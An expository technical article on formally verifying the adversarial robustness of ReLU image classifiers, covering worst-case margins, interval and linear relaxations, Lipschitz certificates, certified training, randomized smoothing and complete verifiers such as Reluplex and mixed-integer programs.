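# Verifying the robustness of neural networks and finding the inputs most likely to fail

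## What a robustness verifier is asked to prove

Neural network verification aims to prove mathematically that a trained network behaves as intended on every input in some range, including untested ones. Its methods come largely from those used to check ordinary software. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) name satisfiability solving and static analysis as the two main approaches in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*. Much of the work addresses a weakness of classifiers, which are networks that sort an input such as a photograph into one of a fixed list of classes. A classifier with excellent test accuracy can change its answer when someone alters the input too slightly for a person to notice.

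A robustness verifier is a program that tries to prove that no small alteration to a given input, called the reference input, changes a neural network's answer. It needs the network, the reference input and a limit on how large the alteration may be.

### The network, the region and the margin

The standard object of study is the ReLU network. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds a vector of constants. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, then replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the rest alone:

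$$\hat{z}^{(i)} = W^{(i)}x^{(i-1)} + b^{(i)}, \qquad x^{(i)} = \max(0, \hat{z}^{(i)}).$$

The last layer has no ReLU. Its outputs are the logits $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$, one number per class, and the network assigns $x$ to the class with the largest logit. Real networks can be large. One image classifier in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) has roughly 230,000 ReLUs.

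A network with two of them is enough to show the problem. Take two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and two hidden neurons:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2).$$

Athavale and colleagues use the same pair in their own running example. Now let there be two classes, A with a constant logit of 2.5 and B with the logit $h_1 + h_2$. Class A leads by

$$m = 2.5 - h_1 - h_2.$$

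At the reference input (0, 0) both neurons output zero, so $m = 2.5$ and the network answers A.

The permitted alterations form the perturbation ball, which contains every input within a distance $\epsilon$ of the reference input $x_0$:

$$B_\epsilon(x_0) = \{x : \|x - x_0\|_\infty \le \epsilon\}.$$

The subscript marks the maximum norm, which measures the distance between two inputs by the largest change in any single coordinate. Under this norm the "ball" is a box, because each coordinate can change independently by up to $\epsilon$. For the two-neuron network with $\epsilon = 1$, it is the square on which $x_1$ and $x_2$ both range from −1 to 1. Typical values of $\epsilon$ are much smaller for images with brightness scaled between 0 and 1. A benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) uses 2/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a standard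 collection of small colour photographs, so each colour value can change by up to two or eight of the 255 steps on the usual scale.

The network is locally robust at $x_0$ if every point of the ball gets the same class as $x_0$:

$$\|x - x_0\|_\infty \le \epsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \operatorname{argmax}_k f_k(x) = \operatorname{argmax}_k f_k(x_0).$$

A point in the ball that the network classifies differently from the original input is a counterexample, or adversarial example. Local robustness requires the network's answer to stay the same across the ball, but not to be correct. A classifier that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign is locally robust at that image if it makes the same mistake at every point in the ball. Researchers therefore usually report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and a verifier proves robust.

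Verifiers work with a number that reveals how close the network comes to changing its mind. Let $y$ be the class at $x_0$, and let

$$m(x) = f_y(x) - \max_{k \ne y} f_k(x)$$

be the lead of that class over its strongest rival. At the reference input itself this lead is the logit margin, the largest output minus the second largest. A logit margin is never negative. Away from the reference input, though, $y$ stays fixed, so $m(x)$ drops below zero once a rival overtakes. The smallest value of $m(x)$ over the whole ball is the worst-case margin, and local robustness comes down to its sign: Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, count a network as robust at $x_0$ exactly when

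$$\min_{x \in B_\epsilon(x_0)} m(x) > 0,$$

so that a tie counts as a failure. A positive minimum excludes every attack within the ball, including those nobody has yet invented.

In the two-neuron network, the point (0.5, 0.5), halfway to a corner of the square, gives $h_1 = 1$ and $h_2 = 0$, so $m = 1.5$. Class A still wins there, but its lead has fallen by 1.0. Two evaluations are not enough to determine whether it wins everywhere in the square.

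One can also turn the question round and ask how far an input lies from the nearest change of class. This distance is the robustness radius:

$$r(x_0) = \inf\{\|\delta\|_\infty : x_0 + \delta \text{ and } x_0 \text{ get different classes}\}.$$

*Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) points out that the radius is also the upper limit of the values of $\epsilon$ for which the network is robust at $x_0$. The radius is in units of the input and depends only on the network and $x_0$, whereas the worst-case margin is in units of the network's output and also depends on the chosen $\epsilon$.

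Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, give a simple example. They fit a linear classifier to five labelled numbers: 0, 0.3 and 0.4 belong to class 0, while 0.7 and 1 belong to class 1. The classifier predicts class 1 when $0.932x - 0.647$ (rounded) is at least zero, so the decision boundary is at about 0.6946. It classifies all five numbers correctly, but the robustness radius is only 0.0054 at 0.7, compared with 0.29 at 0.4.

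### Three possible answers

A verifier can prove local robustness at an input, find a counterexample, or do neither. The input is then proved, refuted or undecided, and De Palma and colleagues code these verdicts as 1, −1 and 0.

A sound verifier never declares a non-robust input robust. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answered "undecided" would be sound. A complete verifier, given enough time, always determines whether an input is robust. An incomplete one may fail to decide on an input that is in fact robust, typically because it computes only a lower bound on the worst-case margin. A positive bound proves that the input is robust, but a negative one leaves the question undecided because the true margin might still be positive.

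A complete verifier is guaranteed to reach an answer only if it has enough time. In practice users impose a limit, and a complete verifier that reaches it returns "undecided" like any other. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports experiments with a limit of 45 seconds of search per query. About 1 percent of the instances timed out on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 5 percent on TaxiNet, a set of images from an aircraft's taxiing camera. Those rates are low, but the 2026 competition's benchmark on CIFAR-10 and a second image collection uses larger networks, which their makers trained specifically to be provably robust. The benchmark's proposer, Konstantin Kaulen, sorted the instances by running time into three bands reaching up to 1,000 seconds and a fourth for timeouts. He describes complete verification as a major computational bottleneck for the whole line of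 work.

The previous year's contest scoring rules give an idea of how the field weighs the three answers. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report ten points for a correct proof or counterexample, none for "unknown" or a timeout, and a penalty of 150 points for a wrong answer, enough to cancel fifteen correct ones.

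The solvers' own vocabulary can trip up a newcomer. Many verifiers take the property they are to prove, negate it, and search for a violation. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, set out the standard language for such queries, in which a user writes down constraints on a network's inputs and outputs. For the two-neuron network the constraints would be

$$-1 \le x_1 \le 1, \qquad -1 \le x_2 \le 1, \qquad f_B(x) \ge f_A(x).$$

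Any point that meets all the constraints is a failure. If the solver finds one, it reports SAT, for "satisfiable", and the network is not robust. If it proves that none exists, it reports UNSAT, and the network is robust. With ten classes, the last constraint is met if any of the other nine scores at least as high as the expected class.

### Attacks and proofs

An attack can search for a counterexample without a verifier. It starts at a point in the ball and changes the input step by step to shrink $m(x)$. Projected gradient descent, the standard attack, uses the network's gradient to choose each step and moves the point back to the ball whenever a step leaves it. Anyone can check a successful attack by running the network on the point it found and reading off the class. The competition's rules rely on this check. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce a valid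 counterexample.

A failed attack tells us little about whether a network is robust. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so its perturbation ball has $2^{3072}$ corners as well as an interior, and an attack tries only a minute fraction of these points. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) note in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* that defences without proofs often turned out to be ineffective against attacks designed specifically for them.

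Attacks therefore give an upper bound on the share of images that are robust, and a sound verifier gives a lower bound. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports both the share of images that AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, could not break and the share that a verifier could prove robust, for each of its networks. The gap between the two is the share of images that were neither broken nor proved robust. Some of these are robust images that the verifier could not prove, and others may be fragile images that the attack missed, but the two percentages don't show how many there are of each.

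Proving robustness also takes more work than disproving it, because a search for a counterexample can stop at the first hit, while a proof has to account for the entire ball. Troxell and colleagues observe that attacks often expose non-robust instances quickly. They consider difficult but robust instances a harder test of a verifier, because it has to prove that no counterexample exists. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Boosting the Robustness Verification of DNN by Identifying the Achilles's Heel*, saw the same pattern with Reluplex, an early complete verifier. UNSAT answers (no counterexample exists) took much longer than SAT answers (a counterexample was found), though even SAT answers could take hours.

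### Why no useful classifier is robust at every input

A classifier on real-valued inputs can be locally robust at every possible $x_0$ for one fixed $\epsilon$ only if it gives every input the same class. Requiring this would be the obvious way to prove robustness once for all inputs, but it is too strict for any useful classifier.

A straight line from an input of class A to an input of class B can be cut into pieces shorter than $\epsilon$. If both ends of every piece had the same class, the two original inputs would share it too. So some piece has ends in different classes, less than $\epsilon$ apart, and each end is a counterexample for the other. This holds for every positive $\epsilon$, because the line can always be cut more finely. In the five-number classifier, robustness fails at 0.6946 however small $\epsilon$ is.

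Izza and Marques-Silva, who prove the result along these lines, add a qualification for discrete inputs, such as digital brightness values. If $\epsilon$ is smaller than one step between values, the ball contains only the reference input, so robustness holds trivially. If $\epsilon$ is one step or more, the impossibility result still applies.

They also draw a stronger conclusion, that "any classifier declared local robust is guaranteed not to be so", and call efforts at certification futile. This goes too far. For the reference input 0.4 with $\epsilon = 0.1$, every point from 0.3 to 0.5 lies well short of the switch, so the certificate for that interval is correct, and a fragile input at 0.6946 does not change that. Their argument does count against checking a sample of inputs and then calling the classifier itself robust. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks'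 Global Robustness*, make the more moderate point that proofs about any number of neighbourhoods imply nothing about unexamined ones.

The theorem also doesn't specify what the fragile inputs look like. The midpoint between a photograph of a cat and one of a truck is an overlay of both, which no camera is likely to produce, and a designer may not care how the network classifies it. Leino and colleagues therefore build networks that can reject an input instead of assigning it a class, and that do so in a band at least $\epsilon$ wide between any two classes. Ideally, only unnatural inputs fall in this band. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen instead require robustness only where the network's confidence is high enough.

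### Two meanings of "weakest input"

Some inputs are bound to be fragile, so it makes sense to look for them. "Weakest input" can mean two things, and the five-number classifier illustrates both.

For the reference input 0.7 and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the ball runs from 0.69 to 0.71. The lead of class 1 is smallest at 0.69, where it is slightly negative, so 0.69 is the worst point of the ball and a counterexample. Every ball has a worst point, even if it contains no counterexample. Around 0.4, with the same $\epsilon$, the worst point is 0.41, and class 0 still leads there comfortably. The margin at the worst point determines whether the reference input is robust, and finding that point means searching a continuous region.

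An input is weak if its robustness radius is small. The five training inputs have radii of about 0.69, 0.39, 0.29, 0.005 and 0.31, in order, so the fourth input, 0.7, is by far the weakest. The candidates here are the reference inputs themselves, so the task is to rank a finite list. Feng and colleagues speak of the "weak points" of a network in this sense, and Ngnawé and colleagues of brittle decisions.

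Computing the radius of every input would give the ranking, but it would require all the work that a ranking should save. Designers care about the network's behaviour around all relevant inputs, whereas most verifiers take the balls one at a time, as *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out. The 2025 competition capped each benchmark at six hours in total, enough for 100 instances with a limit of 3.6 minutes each. At the same limit, the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 could take a verifier 25 days. Computing the logit margins of all 10,000 takes one ordinary run of the network per image.

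## Bounding a network's output over a region of inputs

Incomplete verifiers need only a positive lower bound on the worst-case margin to prove robustness. Most look for one using a relaxation, a simpler set of constraints that allows every behaviour of the network and perhaps some that the network can't produce. The resulting proofs are sound, apart from rounding errors.

### Interval propagation

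The simplest method, interval bound propagation, tracks a lowest and a highest possible value for every number in the network. The ball supplies the first ranges, since each input coordinate lies within $\epsilon$ of the reference input. If the inputs to a layer lie within distances $r$ of centres $c$, its outputs satisfy

$$Wc + b - |W|r \;\le\; \hat z \;\le\; Wc + b + |W|r,$$

where $|W|$ is the weight matrix with every minus sign removed. The ReLU turns a range $[l, u]$ into $[\max(0,l), \max(0,u)]$, and the next layer starts from there. The whole computation costs about as much as two ordinary runs of the network. At the end, the verifier takes the lowest possible logit of the expected class and subtracts the highest possible logit of each rival.

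In the two-neuron network with $\epsilon = 1$, both $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$ range from −2 to 2. Each ReLU therefore outputs a value between 0 and 2, and class B's logit lies between 0 and 4. Class A's logit stays at 2.5, so the margin is at least 2.5 − 4 = −1.5. Because this lower bound is negative, it doesn't establish whether the network predicts class A for every input in the region.

The bound is so low because the method treats the two neurons as independent. The first reaches 2 only at (1, 1) and the second only at (1, −1), so no single input makes both reach 2. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* notes that such errors grow with the depth of the network.

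### Linear relaxation

A better method tracks how each neuron depends on the input. It bounds the ReLU, $h = \max(0, z)$, above and below with straight lines.

Let $l$ and $u$ be bounds on $z$. If $l \ge 0$ the neuron passes $z$ on unchanged, and if $u \le 0$ it outputs zero. Either way it is already linear over the region and the relaxation loses nothing. An unstable neuron has $l < 0 < u$, so its graph runs flat from $(l, 0)$ to the origin and then climbs to $(u, u)$. Because this graph is convex, the line through its two end points never falls below it:

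$$h \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z - l).$$

The line through $(l, 0)$ and $(u, u)$ is the lowest possible linear upper bound, because any upper bound must be at least as high as $h$ at both end points. Since $h$ is at least 0 and at least $z$, every line $\alpha z$ with $0 \le \alpha \le 1$ is a valid lower bound. The upper line and the lower bounds $0$ and $z$ enclose a triangle. For the two-neuron network, where $l = -2$ and $u = 2$, the upper line is $z/2 + 1$, which allows an output of 1 at $z = 0$, where the true output is 0.

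CROWN and DeepPoly, two verifiers from 2018 and 2019, give each neuron one upper and one lower line. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, describe how such methods work backwards from the output:

1. Write the margin as a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer.
2. Replace each neuron with its lower line if its weight is positive and its upper line if its weight is negative, so that the sum can only fall.
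3. Substitute for each $z$ its formula in terms of the layer before.
4. Repeat until only input coordinates remain, in an expression $g^\top x + c$.
5. Take the minimum over the ball, which is $g^\top x_0 + c - \epsilon \sum_i |g_i|$.

For the two-neuron network this gives

$$m \;\ge\; 2.5 - \left(\tfrac{z_1}{2} + 1\right) - \left(\tfrac{z_2}{2} + 1\right) = 0.5 - \tfrac{z_1 + z_2}{2} = 0.5 - x_1 \;\ge\; -0.5.$$

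The coordinate $x_2$ enters the two neurons with opposite signs and cancels out. Interval bounds don't capture this because they keep only the ranges, not the formulas. The linear bound is 1.0 higher but still negative, so the verifier cannot decide.

Drawing the lines requires the bounds $l$ and $u$ for every neuron. A verifier can compute them by running the same backward procedure from each hidden neuron, starting with the first layer. It can also use interval arithmetic, which takes less computation but usually gives looser bounds. Loose bounds in an early layer make the triangles in later layers larger, so the choice of method matters in deep networks.

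The verifier can also choose the lower slopes $\alpha$. In the same network, $h_1 - z_1/2$ equals $|z_1|/2$, so it is never negative. Replacing $h_1$ with the line $\alpha z_1$ leaves $(\alpha - \tfrac12) z_1$, whose minimum is −1 if $\alpha$ is 0 or 1, but 0, the exact answer, if $\alpha$ is one half. CROWN sets each slope by a rule of thumb. Its successor, α-CROWN, adjusts all the slopes by gradient ascent to raise the final bound (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *SDP-CROWN*). Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the search can stop at any time. Adjusting the slopes cannot improve the bound on the two-neuron margin, because both neurons have negative weights there and the bound doesn't use the lower lines.

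### Zonotopes and star sets

Other verifiers push a whole set of values forwards through the network. A zonotope is a set in which each coordinate is a constant plus a weighted sum of shared variables, all ranging from −1 to 1. In the example, $x_1 = e_1$ and $x_2 = e_2$, so $z_1 = e_1 + e_2$ and $z_2 = e_1 - e_2$. At an unstable ReLU the method encloses the graph between two parallel lines, here $z/2$ and $z/2 + 1$, and introduces a new variable for the position between them:

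$$h_1 = \tfrac12 z_1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 e_3, \qquad h_2 = \tfrac12 z_2 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 e_4.$$

The sum $h_1 + h_2$ is $1 + e_1 + \tfrac12 e_3 + \tfrac12 e_4$, which lies between −1 and 3. The upper end again gives a margin of −0.5. The lower end is impossible because ReLUs never output negative numbers. It results from forcing the two lines to be parallel. Salman and colleagues say this restriction is the difference between the zonotope verifier DeepZ and the more precise DeepPoly and CROWN.

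A star set adds linear inequalities between the shared variables, so it can represent the triangle exactly. However, computing a bound from it usually means solving a linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints.

All these representations are in current use. According to the 2025 competition report by Kaulen and colleagues, the winner, α,β-CROWN, uses optimised linear bounds. PyRAT and CORA, which use zonotopes, came third and fourth, and NNV and nnenum, which use star sets, came fifth and sixth. The ranking doesn't isolate the effect of the representation, because the tools also differ in hardware and in how they split undecided problems into smaller ones.

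### Lipschitz bounds

A bound on how fast the margin can change also yields a proof. A number $L$ is a Lipschitz constant of $m$ if

$$|m(x) - m(x')| \;\le\; L\,\|x - x'\|_\infty$$

for all pairs of inputs. Within the ball the margin can then fall by at most $L\epsilon$, so the input is robust whenever $m(x_0) > L\epsilon$. Once $L$ is known, a single run of the network supplies $m(x_0)$ and therefore a certified radius of $m(x_0)/L$.

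The two-neuron network is small enough to find the best $L$ by hand. The margin is $2.5 - 2x_1$ where both neurons are active, $2.5 - x_1 - |x_2|$ where only one is active, and constant where neither is. Changing each coordinate by at most $\delta$ changes the margin by at most $2\delta$, so $L = 2$. The certified radius is 2.5/2 = 1.25, which covers $\epsilon = 1$. On that square the margin is at least 2.5 − 2 = 0.5, so the network is robust. The bound and the radius are both exact, because the margin is 0.5 at (1, 0) and the two classes tie at (1.25, 0).

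Listing the linear pieces is impractical for a large network, and *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) notes that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard. The usual substitute is the product of the layers' constants. Under the maximum norm, a matrix's constant is the largest sum of absolute values in any row. In the example, this is 2 for the first layer and 2 for the margin's output weights. A ReLU has constant 1, so the product is 4, which certifies a radius of only 0.625.

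Interval propagation gives exactly the same result here because both methods bound each neuron using its own worst-case input. Replacing 1 with a general $\epsilon$ in the earlier calculations gives the full comparison.

| Method | Lower bound on the margin | At $\epsilon = 1$ | Proves robustness for $\epsilon$ below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | $2.5 - 4\epsilon$ | −1.5 | 0.625 |
| Product of layer constants | $2.5 - 4\epsilon$ | −1.5 | 0.625 |
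| Linear relaxation | $2.5 - 3\epsilon$ | −0.5 | 0.833 |
| Exact Lipschitz constant | $2.5 - 2\epsilon$ | 0.5 | 1.25 |

A verifier cannot determine robustness from the margin alone. Multiplying every logit by ten makes the margin ten times as large but does not change the robustness radius, because $L$ also grows tenfold. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that a large margin is evidence of robustness only if the constant is known to be small, and they therefore recommend designing the network to control the constant. If every weight matrix is orthogonal, meaning that it preserves Euclidean lengths, every layer has constant 1 and so does the network. Training can use a penalty to push the matrices towards orthogonality, build them from a formula that guarantees it, or keep them orthogonal at each update.

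*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scales the last of these approaches to two billion parameters. It measures perturbations by Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared changes. At a radius of 36/255, its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 73.2 percent, or 81.7 percent with a larger model and artificially generated training images. On ImageNet, a much harder collection with 1,000 classes, certified accuracy is 41.2 percent at the same radius and 22.4 percent at radius 1. The certificates are deterministic, and computing them takes one run per image.

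The main restriction is on architecture. Standard attention, the central operation in transformers, has no finite Lipschitz constant because it multiplies the input by itself. Researchers have built substitutes with a finite constant, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those certified for convolutional networks.

### The convex relaxation barrier

By 2019 many verifiers relied on lines around individual ReLUs. Salman and colleagues tested how much the bounds could improve with better lines. They kept the whole triangle for every neuron, computed the tightest values of $l$ and $u$ that these triangles allow, and solved the resulting linear programs exactly. No method that relaxes each ReLU using only its own $z$ can give a better bound. They also proved that using the dual of the relaxed problem, a common alternative at the time, has the same limit.

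Salman and colleagues ran experiments that took more than 22 CPU-years. One of the networks they tested was an MNIST classifier with two hidden layers of 100 neurons and ordinary training. At $\epsilon = 0.03$, the network misclassified the image or an attack succeeded for 20.4 percent of the test images. A fast linear relaxation failed to certify 75.9 percent, and the best possible one still failed on 65.7 percent. An exact solver with an hour per image reduced this to 48.7 percent, so many of the failures came from the relaxation. They called this limit on relaxations the convex relaxation barrier.

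The two-neuron network shows where it comes from. At (1, 0) both $z_1$ and $z_2$ equal 1, and each triangle allows an output of 1.5. Together the triangles allow $h_1 + h_2 = 3$, so the bound stays at −0.5 whichever lines the verifier uses.

One way past the barrier is to consider a neuron's inputs separately instead of their sum. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) does this while still treating one neuron at a time, and its fast algorithm beat the strongest method that the barrier permits. On the two-neuron network, the idea gives the exact answer. Since $x_1$ is at most 1 and $x_2$ is at least −1, the first neuron satisfies $h_1 \le 1 + x_2$. Likewise, $h_2 \le 1 - x_2$. Adding the two gives $h_1 + h_2 \le 2$, so the margin is at least 0.5.

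Another way is to constrain several neurons jointly. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) gives the example of the maximum of two numbers between 0 and 1, which a network can compute as $x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. The triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5, but the true maximum is 1. A relaxation that also relates the ReLU to the neuron carrying $x_2$ gives the exact bound. The triangle relaxation alone can't give exact bounds for any network that computes this function.

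Their main theorem, however, shows that even a relaxation that treats all the neurons of a layer jointly, and as tightly as a convex set allows, can give bounds that are wrong by an arbitrarily large amount. In their example, a hidden layer maps a square to a triangle with a spike along each axis. The smallest convex set around this shape also contains the point (1, 1), which no input reaches. The next layers compute $|u_1 - 1| + |u_2 - 1|$, which is at least 1 on the true shape but 0 at (1, 1). A relaxation that covers several layers at once has the same problem unless it covers the entire network.

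Joint constraints can reduce the number of subproblems a verifier has to solve. When a verifier splits a region into pieces, the tightest layer-wise relaxation never needs more pieces in the worst case than a single-neuron relaxation, and Mao and colleagues construct networks for which it needs exponentially fewer. However, computing each bound takes a lot of computation. In practice, verifiers add only some joint constraints. For example, α,β-CROWN uses cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that rule out impossible combinations of neuron values.

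### Semidefinite bounds

Semidefinite programming captures the links between neurons more systematically. The ReLU $h = \max(0, z)$ is equivalent to three conditions:

$$h \ge 0, \qquad h - z \ge 0, \qquad h\,(h - z) = 0.$$

Only the last constraint is hard, because it multiplies variables. A semidefinite relaxation replaces each product with a new variable and requires the matrix of all these products to be positive semidefinite, as every actual matrix of products is. Entries such as $h_1 h_2$ describe how two neurons vary together. With $n$ neurons, the matrix has about $n^2$ entries and the running time grows roughly as $n^3$, which Chiu and colleagues consider prohibitive beyond about 10,000 neurons.

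SDP-CROWN uses semidefinite theory only to improve the constant term in CROWN's linear bounds, and adds one parameter per layer. CROWN computes these bounds over a box, so they can be loose for Euclidean perturbations: the smallest box around a ball of radius $\rho$ in $n$ dimensions has corners at distance $\sqrt{n}\,\rho$ from the center. For example, CROWN's lower bound for $-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ over the square enclosing the disc of radius 1 is $-(x_1 + x_2)/2 - 1$, which falls to −1.71 on the disc. SDP-CROWN keeps the slopes and raises the constant from −1 to −0.71, which brings the bound's minimum on the disc to −1.41, the true minimum of the function.

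On a CIFAR-10 network with about 65,000 neurons, at a Euclidean radius of 8/255, α-CROWN verified 2.5 percent of 200 images, and multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants verified 47.5 percent. SDP-CROWN verified 63.5 percent, taking 73 seconds per image, and attacks showed that no method could exceed 72.5 percent. Chiu and colleagues had retrained the network to have a small Lipschitz bound, which partly explains why such a crude product did so well. On a small MNIST network, SDP-CROWN verified only 32.5 percent, while a full semidefinite method came within one point of the 54 percent limit set by attacks. The full method took about 18 minutes per image, compared with 2.5 seconds for SDP-CROWN. These results do not apply to the maximum norm, where the region is already a box and the mismatch that SDP-CROWN corrects does not arise.

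### Training networks for easy certification

The network, as well as the method, affects how loose a bound is. Salman and colleagues also tested an MNIST network trained to minimise a linear relaxation's bound on the error. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, the best triangle relaxation failed to certify 17.2 percent of images, close to the 14.5 percent that were misclassified or not robust.

Certified training builds on this effect. For each training image, it computes a lower bound on the worst-case margins, converts it into an upper bound on the worst-case loss, and adjusts the weights to reduce that upper bound. Adversarial training instead attacks each image and trains on the result, which only gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network withstood the AutoAttack suite on 72.4 percent of images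 at $\epsilon = 2/255$, but the verifier α,β-CROWN did not prove the network robust on any of the first ten images, with 1,000 seconds for each.

Interval bounds are the loosest available, yet they work better in training than tighter relaxations. One explanation is that tight relaxations make the training loss less smooth and harder to minimise. Training with interval bounds alone greatly reduces ordinary accuracy, so recent methods also train on attacked images. MTL-IBP uses a weighted average of the interval loss and the loss on attacked images. AD-CERT, the new method in the distillation paper, replaces the loss on attacked images with a distillation loss. This trains the network to give the same class probabilities on attacked images that an adversarially trained "teacher" gives on the clean ones.

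The paper reports these percentages for CIFAR-10 under the maximum norm:

| Training method | Accuracy, no perturbation (2/255 model) | Certified at 2/255 | Accuracy, no perturbation (8/255 model) | Certified at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals only | 67.5 | 56.0 | 48.5 | 35.3 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8 | 64.4 | 54.3 | 35.4 |
| AD-CERT | 79.2 | 65.1 | 53.7 | 35.8 |
| SortNet | 67.7 | 56.9 | 54.8 | 40.4 |

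SortNet, which leads clearly at the larger radius, is not a ReLU network; its architecture has a Lipschitz constant of 1 by design. These figures are not comparable with those for LipNeXt because they cover different regions, neither of which contains the other. A maximum-norm box of 2/255 has corners at a Euclidean distance of about 111/255, while a Euclidean ball of radius 36/255 allows a single colour value to change by 36 steps, where the box allows only 2.

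At 8/255, the ReLU methods are within about half a point of each other, and the oldest is only slightly behind. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled. They tuned each method automatically and compared the whole range of trade-offs between ordinary and certified accuracy. Older methods did considerably better than the literature suggested. *CTBENCH* (2024) similarly found that much of the advantage of newer methods disappears when the baselines are tuned as carefully.

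Published figures are probably also somewhat too high, because researchers in this field commonly tune their settings on the same test images they use for the final score. When Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos tuned on separate images instead, every method did worse. They followed the common practice for their own best results, to allow comparison, so those results have the same problem.

The same experiments suggest that long time limits add little for such networks. Cutting the verifier's limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per CIFAR-10 image left the best trade-offs unchanged. For the MTL-IBP networks at 2/255, total verification time fell from 1,311 hours to 208.

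### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee about a different classifier. It takes any base classifier $f$, adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to the input many times, and answers with the class that $f$ returns most often. This majority vote is the smoothed classifier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter gave its now standard certificate in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). If the most common class has probability at least $p_A$ under the noise and every other class at most $p_B$, the vote cannot change within the Euclidean radius

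$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The idea is that a small shift of the input moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so it can't change the vote shares by much.

With noise of $\sigma = 0.5$ added to the input (0, 0), the two-neuron network answers A about 99.4 percent of the time, which gives a radius of just under 1.25. In practice the user has to estimate this probability by sampling. If the network returns A for all 100 noisy copies, and the user accepts a 0.1 percent risk of a false certificate, the best lower bound is $p_A \ge 0.933$, which gives a radius of 0.75. Ten thousand copies would typically raise the radius to about 1.2.

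The guarantee is therefore probabilistic, and more confidence or a larger radius requires more runs of the network. It covers only the smoothed classifier's vote, not the base network on its own, and taking the vote requires many runs for every prediction. In October 2026, Brau and colleagues still regarded the number of runs as a serious obstacle to applying the method. The method's great advantage is that it needs no access to the network's weights or structure, so it can certify a smoothed transformer as easily as a smoothed two-neuron network.

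## Exact verification as a search for the weakest point in a region

A complete verifier has to determine the sign of the worst-case margin, but it can do this with lower and upper bounds, without computing the margin exactly. A relaxation gives a lower bound. Every point the verifier tries gives an upper bound, because the worst-case margin is the smallest margin in the region. In the two-neuron network with $\epsilon = 1$, the linear lower bound is −0.5, and the point (1, 0) gives an upper bound of 0.5. Zero lies between these bounds, so the verifier has to keep searching.

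### Reluplex and mixed-integer programming

Reluplex, which Guy Katz and colleagues introduced in 2017, was an early complete verifier for networks with hundreds of neurons. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. Each neuron has one variable for its input $z$ and another for its output $h$, and at first the two can vary independently. The simplex method finds values that satisfy all the linear constraints. Reluplex then repairs neurons whose values violate $h = \max(0, z)$, one at a time. If the same neuron needs too many repairs, Reluplex splits the problem into two cases, one with the neuron active ($z \ge 0$ and $h = z$) and one with it inactive ($z \le 0$ and $h = 0$).

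A counterexample in the two-neuron network needs $h_1 + h_2 \ge 2.5$. The simplex method might return the input (0, 0) with $h_1 = 2$ and $h_2 = 0.5$, although both neurons actually output 0 there. Raising $z_1$ to 2 repairs the first neuron and forces the input to (1, 1). Now $z_2$ is 0, so $h_2$ must drop to 0, and the sum is only 2. Further repairs also fail because no counterexample exists, but Reluplex needs case splits to prove that none exists.

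Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on ACAS Xu, a family of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions. Each network has five inputs and 300 neurons. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In the 2025 competition, three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu instances with a limit of 116 seconds each.

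Vincent Tjeng, Kai Xiao and Russ Tedrake took a different approach and wrote the task as a mixed-integer linear program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each unstable neuron gets a binary variable $a$, equal to 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive, and four constraints:

$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le u\,a, \qquad h \le z - l\,(1 - a).$$

If $a = 1$, the constraints force $h = z$. If $a = 0$, they force $h = 0$ and $z \le 0$. The encoding is exact only because $a$ must be an integer. If $a$ could take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints would describe the triangle of the linear relaxation. Stable neurons need no binary variable.

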